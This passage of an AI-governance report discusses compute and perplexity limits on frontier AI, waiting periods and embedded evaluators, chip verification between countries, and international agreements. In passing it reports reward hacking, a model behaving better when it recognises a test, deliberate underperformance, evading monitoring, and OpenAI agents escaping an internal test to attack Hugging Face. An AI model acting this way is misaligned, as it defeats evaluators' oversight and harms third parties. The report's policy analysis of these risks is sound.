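| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |

On this assumption, regulators would have to cut the ceiling by two-thirds every year just to keep capabilities constant, and they wouldn't know the right rate in advance.

The existing American thresholds already have this problem. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026; roughly, "Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves"). Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ instead. If compute needs fall threefold a year, that tenfold cut would make up for only about two years of progress.

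Compute limits also do not cover what happens after training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that most laws on frontier AI rest on the assumption that bigger training runs produce more capable models. At the time, companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. That reasoning uses compute each time someone asks a question, so a count that stops at the end of training leaves it out. A developer can also stay under a ceiling by splitting a project into several runs, or by training a small model on a large model's answers.

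A limit on all the compute a company owns would be harder to dodge than a limit on single runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. The same chips also serve customers, so a total limit would either shrink the company's business or require inspectors who can tell research from ordinary use.

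### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The base-2 logarithms of these probabilities, with the minus signs dropped, are 1, 2 and 3. Their average, 2, is called the loss. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, so here it is 2² = 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A lower loss or perplexity means better predictions.

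In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then measure its loss, or prediction error. Better algorithms lower the loss just as more compute does, so they wouldn't weaken a limit on loss the way they weaken a limit on compute. A METR employee made a similar point in a personal comment that appears in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

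In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed the measure on 22 November and published his company's figures. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761 and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on a series of limits and to pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the post doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a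 lab that broke it.

Pachocki argues for perplexity partly because benchmarks stop tracking progress once models get close to the maximum score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. A limit written in MMLU points would have become useless within a few years. Loss, however, keeps falling as models improve, and a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

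Knowing which value is dangerous is much harder. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Labs would therefore have to guess the first limit or set it close to their current level.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own losses in return, and argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. These are some of the figures as 机器之心 reports them:

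| Model | Loss, on its developer's own scale | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A very low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a high loss may still be capable.

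In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov made a first estimate of how much a cap on loss would slow AI progress. He fitted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same were true of the leading labs, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, which would be a substantial slowdown. It would have to last about two years to delay progress by one. But Ivanov isn't sure that his result carries over to the leading labs, and labs facing a cap would put more effort into improvements it didn't restrict.

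Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the text the model was trained on. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers don't choose a product by its loss. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. By contrast, a lab that wanted a low capability score would have to make its product worse or lie about it.

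Honest labs would also have trouble comparing their numbers, since they divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. This problem looks fixable. Ivanov corrected for the differences in tokens and measured perplexity on code, web text and a mixed collection, and the choice of text made little difference to his result. Evaluators could run every lab's pretrained model on the same unpublished text if the labs gave them access.

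The third objection is that a cap would push labs towards small pretrained models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. He also reports misalignment scores from automated audits of four recent Claude models. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored worst at 3.19, while Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

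Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Fable 5.2 was the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved better because it knew it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite concern, because as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve as well. His first two objections are much better supported than his third and are enough to rule out loss as the only limit.

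凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI proposes a speed-limit sign for AI, and Anthropic replies that one measure isn't enough") lists what Kaplan would track alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Capability scores have weaknesses too. They depend partly on how hard the tester tries, and Kaplan's comparison tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public form. Models might also deliberately underperform when they recognise a test. Capability can be scored only once the model exists, when its developer may already be using it.

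### Limits on AI doing AI research

Amodei's proposed waiting period would limit recursive self-improvement directly, by preventing developers from using a new frontier model to work on its successor while evaluators test it. It is the easiest limit to understand because it is measured in days.

The length of the wait affects how much a model can help build its successor. Anthropic's three unreleased models on Kaplan's chart date from August, September and November 2026. With the 14-day wait Anthropic has now adopted, each could have spent weeks helping to build the next. A 90-day wait, the top of Amodei's range, would have kept each from working on its immediate successor.

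A waiting period doesn't restrict older models, so a company could run more copies of them. It also relies on definitions that companies could exploit. A lab could train one model continuously and never declare it finished. It could also classify work on coding tools as product engineering, even though better coding tools speed up research. Safety research would presumably be exempt, although it often makes models more useful.

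A law could instead limit the share of research that AI does. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that this share and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance. But nobody has a good unit for the share, because AI can write nearly all of a company's code while people still make the decisions that determine how fast research goes. Companies could log how much compute AI agents use for research, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much human review counts as control. For now, a waiting period is cruder but more enforceable, though outsiders would need access to the company's internal records to check it.

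### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are meant to provide that access. Under Amodei's plan, a team from an organisation such as METR would have employee-like access to the company. It would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, examining the training process as well as finished models. Such a team could run the agreed test text on a pretrained model, read the compute logs, and see whether anyone was using a new model for research during a waiting period.

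OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to the idea, and in late November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The arrangement is voluntary. The Hugging Face incident shows why continuous access matters. METR's investigators arrived only after the attack, while a team already on site might have heard about the first warning signs in late May, six weeks before the attack.

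Karpf objected to the comparison with bank supervisors because supervisors have the force of law behind them. Even legal force may not be enough, since the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 open findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed in March 2023. They had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. Evaluators who can report only to a company's own management are closer to consultants than to supervisors. An agreement on pacing therefore needs to specify who receives the evaluators' reports, how soon, and what that body may order a company to do.

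### Checks between countries

A government might trust an embedded evaluator's reports on its own companies but would be unlikely to rely on an evaluator chosen by a rival. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how two countries, such as the United States and China, could check on each other. Scher and Thiergart were at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute but present the views as their own. They assume that governments would try hard to cheat and that the political will for an agreement exists.

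The proposal starts with a register of AI chips. Countries declare what they have, inspectors visit data centres to count the chips, and security cameras then show whether any leave. New chips enter the register at the factory. This is practical because few companies can make advanced chips, and it could begin immediately.

A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the answer. An answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. A cheat can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. However, the chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can have another device answer from the right place.

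The location of chips doesn't show what they are used for, so a data centre's operator would also keep a log of its work. The 10,000 chips in the example above provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and training a model with 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million. The operator would have to account for at least 68% of the hours to prove that no such run took place. If one run could be split across ten data centres of that size, their operators would have to account for about 97% of the combined hours.

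Inspectors can test a log by re-running a random sample of its entries. If a tenth of the entries are false, re-running 30 gives a 96% chance of catching at least one false entry. But the inspectors need a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

These are their estimates of how ready the main methods are:

| Method | What it could show | Readiness in late 2024 |
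| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Could start at once |
| Whistle-blower programmes and interviews | Many kinds of breach, if someone knows and talks | Likely to work, with strong precedent |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Chips can serve users but can't efficiently join a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology |
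| Secure processor attached to each chip | Whether the chip is doing the declared work | One version needs under two years, then fitting to existing chips |
| Re-running logged work | Whether logs are honest | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Model tests in a sealed part of the chip | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Basic versions soon, perhaps not secure against a state |

The third method works because training a model requires faster connections between chips than using one does. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips running a trained model mainly send out text. Inspectors could allow a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. To check this, they would need to inspect the cables but would not need access to the code.

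Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, although most of the methods they survey require years of research first. This is possible because physical access can replace missing technology. For example, if inspectors can visit a data centre, its chips don't need to report their own location.

However, their most developed methods check the size of training runs, and Kaplan's figures show that size is an increasingly poor guide to capability. They acknowledge that agreements may also have to cover reinforcement learning and everyday use. Counting chips can't measure a model's loss or how much research it does, so countries would need something like embedded evaluators from an international body, or the sealed tests at the bottom of the table.

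### Would secret projects escape?

Some training runs could be hidden. The 10,000 chips in the example need roughly 14 megawatts, which a medium-sized industrial site might use, so satellite images and electricity bills won't reliably reveal them. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips for this reason. Better algorithms make runs easier to hide every year. In the table at the start of the section, a run that needs 32,000 chips today needs only 3,600 two years later, and a country could spread those over several small sites.

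A secret project would still face serious obstacles. It would need chips that were never registered or that left the register unnoticed, and it would need many more of them for experiments than for the final training run. Any of its researchers might also reveal it. If, for example, chip tracking, inspections and whistle-blowers each had an independent 40% chance of exposing the project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78%.

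Whether that is enough depends on the payoff from cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B, a one-in-four chance of discovery was enough to deter cheating when the payoff for going undetected was 6. If that payoff were 20, because the winner could dominate everyone else, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 83%. So imperfect checks can support a modest slowdown while AI is still some way from giving anyone decisive power, but a permanent ban on superintelligence needs much better ones.

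### Would inspection expose secrets?

Companies fear that checks would expose their methods, and governments fear the same for their military work. Both have reason to worry, because the checks that are ready now need people inside data centres, who could learn about a site's security or try to steal a model. An evaluator with employee-like access to a company would also see its best ideas and might later work for a competitor. Most checks that would reveal less need more research.

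Verification methods vary widely in how much secret information they expose. Counting chips reveals how much computing power a country has but almost nothing about its models. Limiting the links between chips requires no access to code, and location signals can be vague enough to show only a chip's region. Arms control provides a precedent in the New START treaty, under which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads beneath covers that hid their design. Military data centres are harder to check because even the number of chips there may be secret, but a treaty that exempted them would give countries an obvious place to cheat.

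There is now some direct evidence that companies will accept the competitive risk of disclosure. Loss curves were among the labs' most closely guarded figures, and Pachocki admits that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. OpenAI published them anyway, and Anthropic followed within two weeks. However, a figure in a blog post is far less sensitive than the training methods behind it. Evaluators would need to see some of those methods, so companies could reasonably ask for confidentiality rules and a period during which a departing evaluator may not join a rival.

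## What each side wants from international rules, and what states have agreed

States have signed many agreements about AI since 2023, but none limits how fast anyone may develop it. That suits accelerationists, who mostly want each country to make its own rules. Pacing AI development would require an agreement between the few governments that host frontier companies, while a ban would require nearly every government to join and someone to enforce the ban.

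### National freedom and exported technology

The Trump administration has made the accelerationist position official policy. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. A year later he told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports.

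The administration wants common standards to spread through trade. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a plan to export American AI technology so widely that American standards become the world's in practice. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios offered other countries this technology as "real AI sovereignty", according to New India Abroad (2026). A country that accepts can write its own laws about using AI. But it will depend on American companies for updates and on the American government for permission to buy chips, so it gains less independence than the term "sovereignty" suggests.

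The best argument for national rules is that governments make mistakes. If one country regulates badly, people can see that its neighbours are doing better, and its companies can move. A bad worldwide rule would be harder to recognise, and companies would have nowhere to move.

This works well for harms that stay inside a country, but AI agents can easily cross borders. On the day Kratsios spoke in 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australia could have regulated every AI company on its territory and still suffered the intrusion. American officials partly accept this. In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but open to working more closely with allies on some security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global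 AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)).

### Pacing among a few states

Most frontier models come from companies in the United States and China, so a limit that both governments enforced would cover most of the frontier. With so few parties, cheating is easier to notice, but either government can block an agreement by refusing. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" and that he wouldn't "stifle growth" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

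The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is the official text that comes closest to pacing. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published it on 21 September, asking UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". States could agree on a halt at such a meeting, but crossing a threshold would not trigger one automatically.

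Two days later, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Security Council that AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (roughly, "Security Council discusses AI development and responses to its security risks"; Shang and Tan, 2026). This describes pacing well, but he didn't propose a number or a test.

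Amodei spoke at the same meeting, eleven days after publishing his essay on pacing. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists the three kinds of agreement he proposed:

1. Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
2. Systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments.
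3. Common standards for testing models, with a notification system for serious incidents.

None of these would directly slow anyone down. Starting with them is sensible because any limit needs an agreed measure first, but it meant the Council had nothing to decide about the speed of AI development.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a detailed draft of a ban in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Aaron Scher, whose work on verification the previous section described, is one of its authors. They want to stop dangerous advances "while preserving access to current, safe AI applications". The main articles would work as follows:

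- **Training.** Members would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and more than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model. Inspectors would monitor smaller runs down to 10²².
- **Chips.** Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility.
- **Research.** Members would outlaw research that makes AI more capable or its training more efficient, as well as research that makes the agreement harder to verify.
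- **Inspection.** An international technical body would collect information, inspect suspicious sites and revise the thresholds.
- **Enforcement.** Members could take "protective actions" against a project that endangered the agreement, including sabotage and, in the last resort, military strikes on its hardware.

These limits are very strict. The 10,000 chips in the previous section's example would reach 10²⁴ operations in less than three days, and by outside estimates GPT-4's training took about 20 times that many operations. Sixteen such chips would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴, so a small undeclared cluster isn't much of a threat with today's algorithms.

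At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency assumed in the previous section, though, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will fit under the ceiling in a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The research restrictions are the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but have no similar way to track ideas, and a discovery that makes medical AI more efficient may do the same for a general-purpose model.

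The United States and China would lead the coalition at first, and other countries would join them. Nearly all countries would have to join, because a single one outside the treaty with 10,000 chips could exceed the training limit in a long weekend. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. There is some support outside government, where more than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

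In *Statement*, Future of Life Institute president Aguirre (2026) proposes measures that each country could adopt immediately, without a treaty. Every country would license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt work on recursive self-improvement, and close its market to companies that fail basic safety requirements. Exclusion from a large market would be a serious threat, but it would have less effect on models that a company uses only in its own laboratories, where recursive self-improvement would happen.

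### What exists so far

| Agreement or body | Date | Who joined, and who didn't | Binding? | Does it limit speed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No | No |
| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first | No | Only if a company exceeds a risk threshold it set itself |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | The EU's 27 members | Yes | No, but regulators can take a model off the EU market |
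| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature September 2024 | The EU, UK, US and others, but not China | Yes, for those that ratify it, once in force | No |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, but not the US or UK | No | No |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Created August 2025 | Open to all UN members; the US opposed the panel's appointment | No | No |
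| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | No | No |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at first, but not the US or China | No | No |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies on one official list, but not the US, China, Google or Meta | No | No |
| Guterres's global framework | Proposed November 2026 | Nobody yet | Undecided | Not in the proposed starting point |

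### From safety to action and impact

The names and agendas of the four summits show how their purpose changed. The British government called the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. Its declaration recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. The Seoul summit six months later added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. The French called their February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and the Indian government called the one in New Delhi a year later the AI Impact Summit.

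Of all the summits, Seoul came closest to restraining AI development. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no government was responsible for checking them.

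In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the final statement on making AI inclusive and sustainable. The American refusal was accelerationist, with Vance warning against excessive regulation. The British government refused for other reasons, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with national security.

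Several things moved the summits away from safety. The American government changed in January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that came close to the best American ones, which made falling behind seem a more urgent danger than going too fast. The hosts also had their own interests. France wanted investment and had a promising AI company, Mistral. President Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of planned private spending on AI. India wanted AI to help with development.

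The growing number of countries at the summits probably mattered as much as any of this. Most of those that joined after Bletchley had no frontier company to restrain, so they cared more about getting AI than about slowing it down. The summits would have shifted their focus towards AI's impact even under a different American president, though perhaps more slowly.

The New Delhi declaration also shows that signing can commit a state to very little. On 20 February, Kratsios told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States still endorsed the declaration, which it could do because the declaration was voluntary.

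The word "safety" returned to the titles of AI meetings after the Hugging Face incident. Macron hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, and two weeks later Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety.

### Binding law in Europe

Both binding agreements originated in Europe. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence, lets states exempt national security work, and lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. States must also consider whether to suspend or ban particular uses of AI that violate human rights. That could lead to a ban on some kinds of surveillance, but it is unlikely to slow the development of the most advanced AI. The convention needs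 five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members.

The EU's AI Act is much stronger. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A year later the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. No other agreement in the table gives anyone comparable power over a frontier company. But the Commission can't order an American company to stop training a model in the United States.

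The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, have moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys have moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission proposed these delays in November 2025, and the European Parliament and national governments agreed to them in 2026. The technical standards that companies were to follow weren't ready, and European businesses had complained that the rules would hold them back.

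Accelerationists can count the postponements as a victory, but the delays changed little for frontier AI because the duties for the most powerful models stayed in place. The people who lose most are those who might face unfair treatment from the use of ordinary AI in the meantime. Critics like Gebru, who care most about present harms, therefore have more reason to complain than Amodei or Yudkowsky.

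### The UN's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence and the dialogue gives every government a place to discuss it, but neither body can make rules. The United States still objected. In February 2026, it and Paraguay voted against appointing the experts, while 117 countries voted in favour.

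The panel moved quickly by UN standards, releasing a brief on what the Hugging Face incident showed on 21 September 2026, less than a month after OpenAI and METR published their accounts of it. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, says the panel warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Aguirre reports that the panel considers current safeguards to be "unravelling". Both accounts can be right, because safeguards can get worse while the chance of a catastrophe is still small.

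AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Assembly debate, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But governments disagree about who should govern it. China called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls and that international dialogue must proceed by consensus, which would let any one state block a decision. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants a single set of global safety standards and plans to pursue them when Britain leads the G20 in 2027 (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026).

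The Call for Control stayed open for more signatures, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries by the next day. The first list included none of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States). A new institution could start without them, but it would have no authority over the companies that most need oversight.

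### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

Governments and companies both signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, but sources differ on who signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, but the United States didn't sign.

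The signers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, faster warnings about serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistle-blowers. Developers also committed to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". That includes the stage at which OpenAI's agents got loose, and a slowdown would need such mechanisms too. But the signers didn't say when a company must use them. Developers promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and a company could easily decide that it wasn't appropriate. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacked enforcement power, which seems fair.

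On 23 November, at the close of the summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and urged UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The framework could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). In September he had also called for the conditions for "responsible pacing", but this starting point doesn't include a limit on speed.

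A year is enough for another declaration but very short for binding rules. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's first proposal to a law in force, even though EU members already shared a parliament and a court. Guterres also leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all the work. The best chance may be to get states to agree on testing methods. The Call for Control and the Paris Call both support this, and even the companies have asked for it.

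### Countries without frontier companies

Most countries can't slow frontier AI down because they have none of the companies building it. Many worry more about being left out. At a summit in Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for shared regional pools of AI chips, which would give countries a basic level of computing power. The Bridgetown Call to Action, the summit's final document, calls for more investment in AI in the Global South. Along with access, participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

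Pacing and access are largely compatible goals, because pacing concerns future models and access is mostly about who can use existing ones. A clinic in Barbados that needs help reading X-rays would benefit far more from a reliable internet connection and a cheap current model than from next year's frontier model. Slower frontier development would also give poorer countries more time to train people and write laws.

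Limits on chips conflict with poorer countries' interest in developing their own AI. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, a regional pool of more than 16 H100 chips would need international monitoring, and nobody could use it for a training run above the draft's ceiling. Countries that already had AI industries would keep their experts and their best existing models, while newcomers would have to stop well short of that level. Poorer countries would have good reason to refuse unless they got something in return, such as guaranteed access to existing models.

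Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, offered the Security Council a different solution. He wants more open-source AI, which would give poorer countries models they could run without anyone's permission. He considers the "asymmetry of powerful AI", between a few companies or countries and everyone else, a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. His company hosts open models, so he has an interest in promoting them, but OpenAI's agents also attacked his company. Open models make access easier to guarantee, but they also make a ban much harder to enforce because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

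### Would an atomic energy agency for AI work?

People who want international control of AI often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the UN's members founded in 1957. In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Barrot compared AI with the atom at the Security Council in 2026.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and agree to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear sites. In return, they get help with peaceful uses such as power and medicine. Inspectors track uranium and plutonium, and they treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb.

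Parts of the nuclear non-proliferation system would suit AI well. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few very expensive plants, and inspectors can count the chips. Poorer countries might accept a similar exchange of help for inspections. The system's record is also encouraging. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

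The comparison fails in other ways. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes. If it fell from 25 kilograms as fast as compute needs did in the previous section's example, a bomb would need less than one kilogram after three years. A thief who steals an AI model can also make as many copies as they like, which is impossible with uranium.

The most serious problem is that the IAEA was never meant to restrain the leading nuclear powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and the world's stockpile grew from roughly 38,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. It fell only after the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated cuts. An agency on the same model could stop Kenya or Norway from building superintelligence while the United States and China kept developing it. It could help enforce a ban only after both of them had accepted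 one.

Aviation may be a better model for testing standards. On 24 November, Guterres named aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as industries that earned trust because governments held their companies to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Countries agree on minimum aviation safety standards through a UN agency, and the EU bans airlines from countries that don't enforce them properly. Even the most powerful countries have a reason to comply, because their airlines want to land abroad. Frontier AI companies want foreign customers too, so a group of countries with large markets could require common tests without waiting for every government to agree. But the comparison is imperfect because AI systems can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

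## Rivalry and cooperation between the United States and China

The most common objection to slowing AI down is that China would carry on. In September 2026 Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins", as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports. Amodei wants a slower pace but shares some of this fear, warning in his September essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese ones.

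### The argument from Chinese competition

In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. American companies lead Chinese ones by months rather than years.
2. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, they will lose that lead.
3. Whoever leads in AI will gain great military and economic power.
4. China is racing for that power and would use it badly.
5. China would refuse to slow down, or would agree and then cheat.
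6. A slowdown would therefore put a less careful, authoritarian country in front without delaying dangerous AI by much.

The argument that a careful American company should reach superintelligence first doesn't assume that AI is safe, so even someone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone can accept it. But the argument fails if any of its steps is wrong, and critics doubt several of them. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he considers Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

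### How large the lead is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public American models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity.

Both estimates leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's best internal model is ahead of its best public one, so the real American lead is probably larger. It is hard to know by how much, because Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

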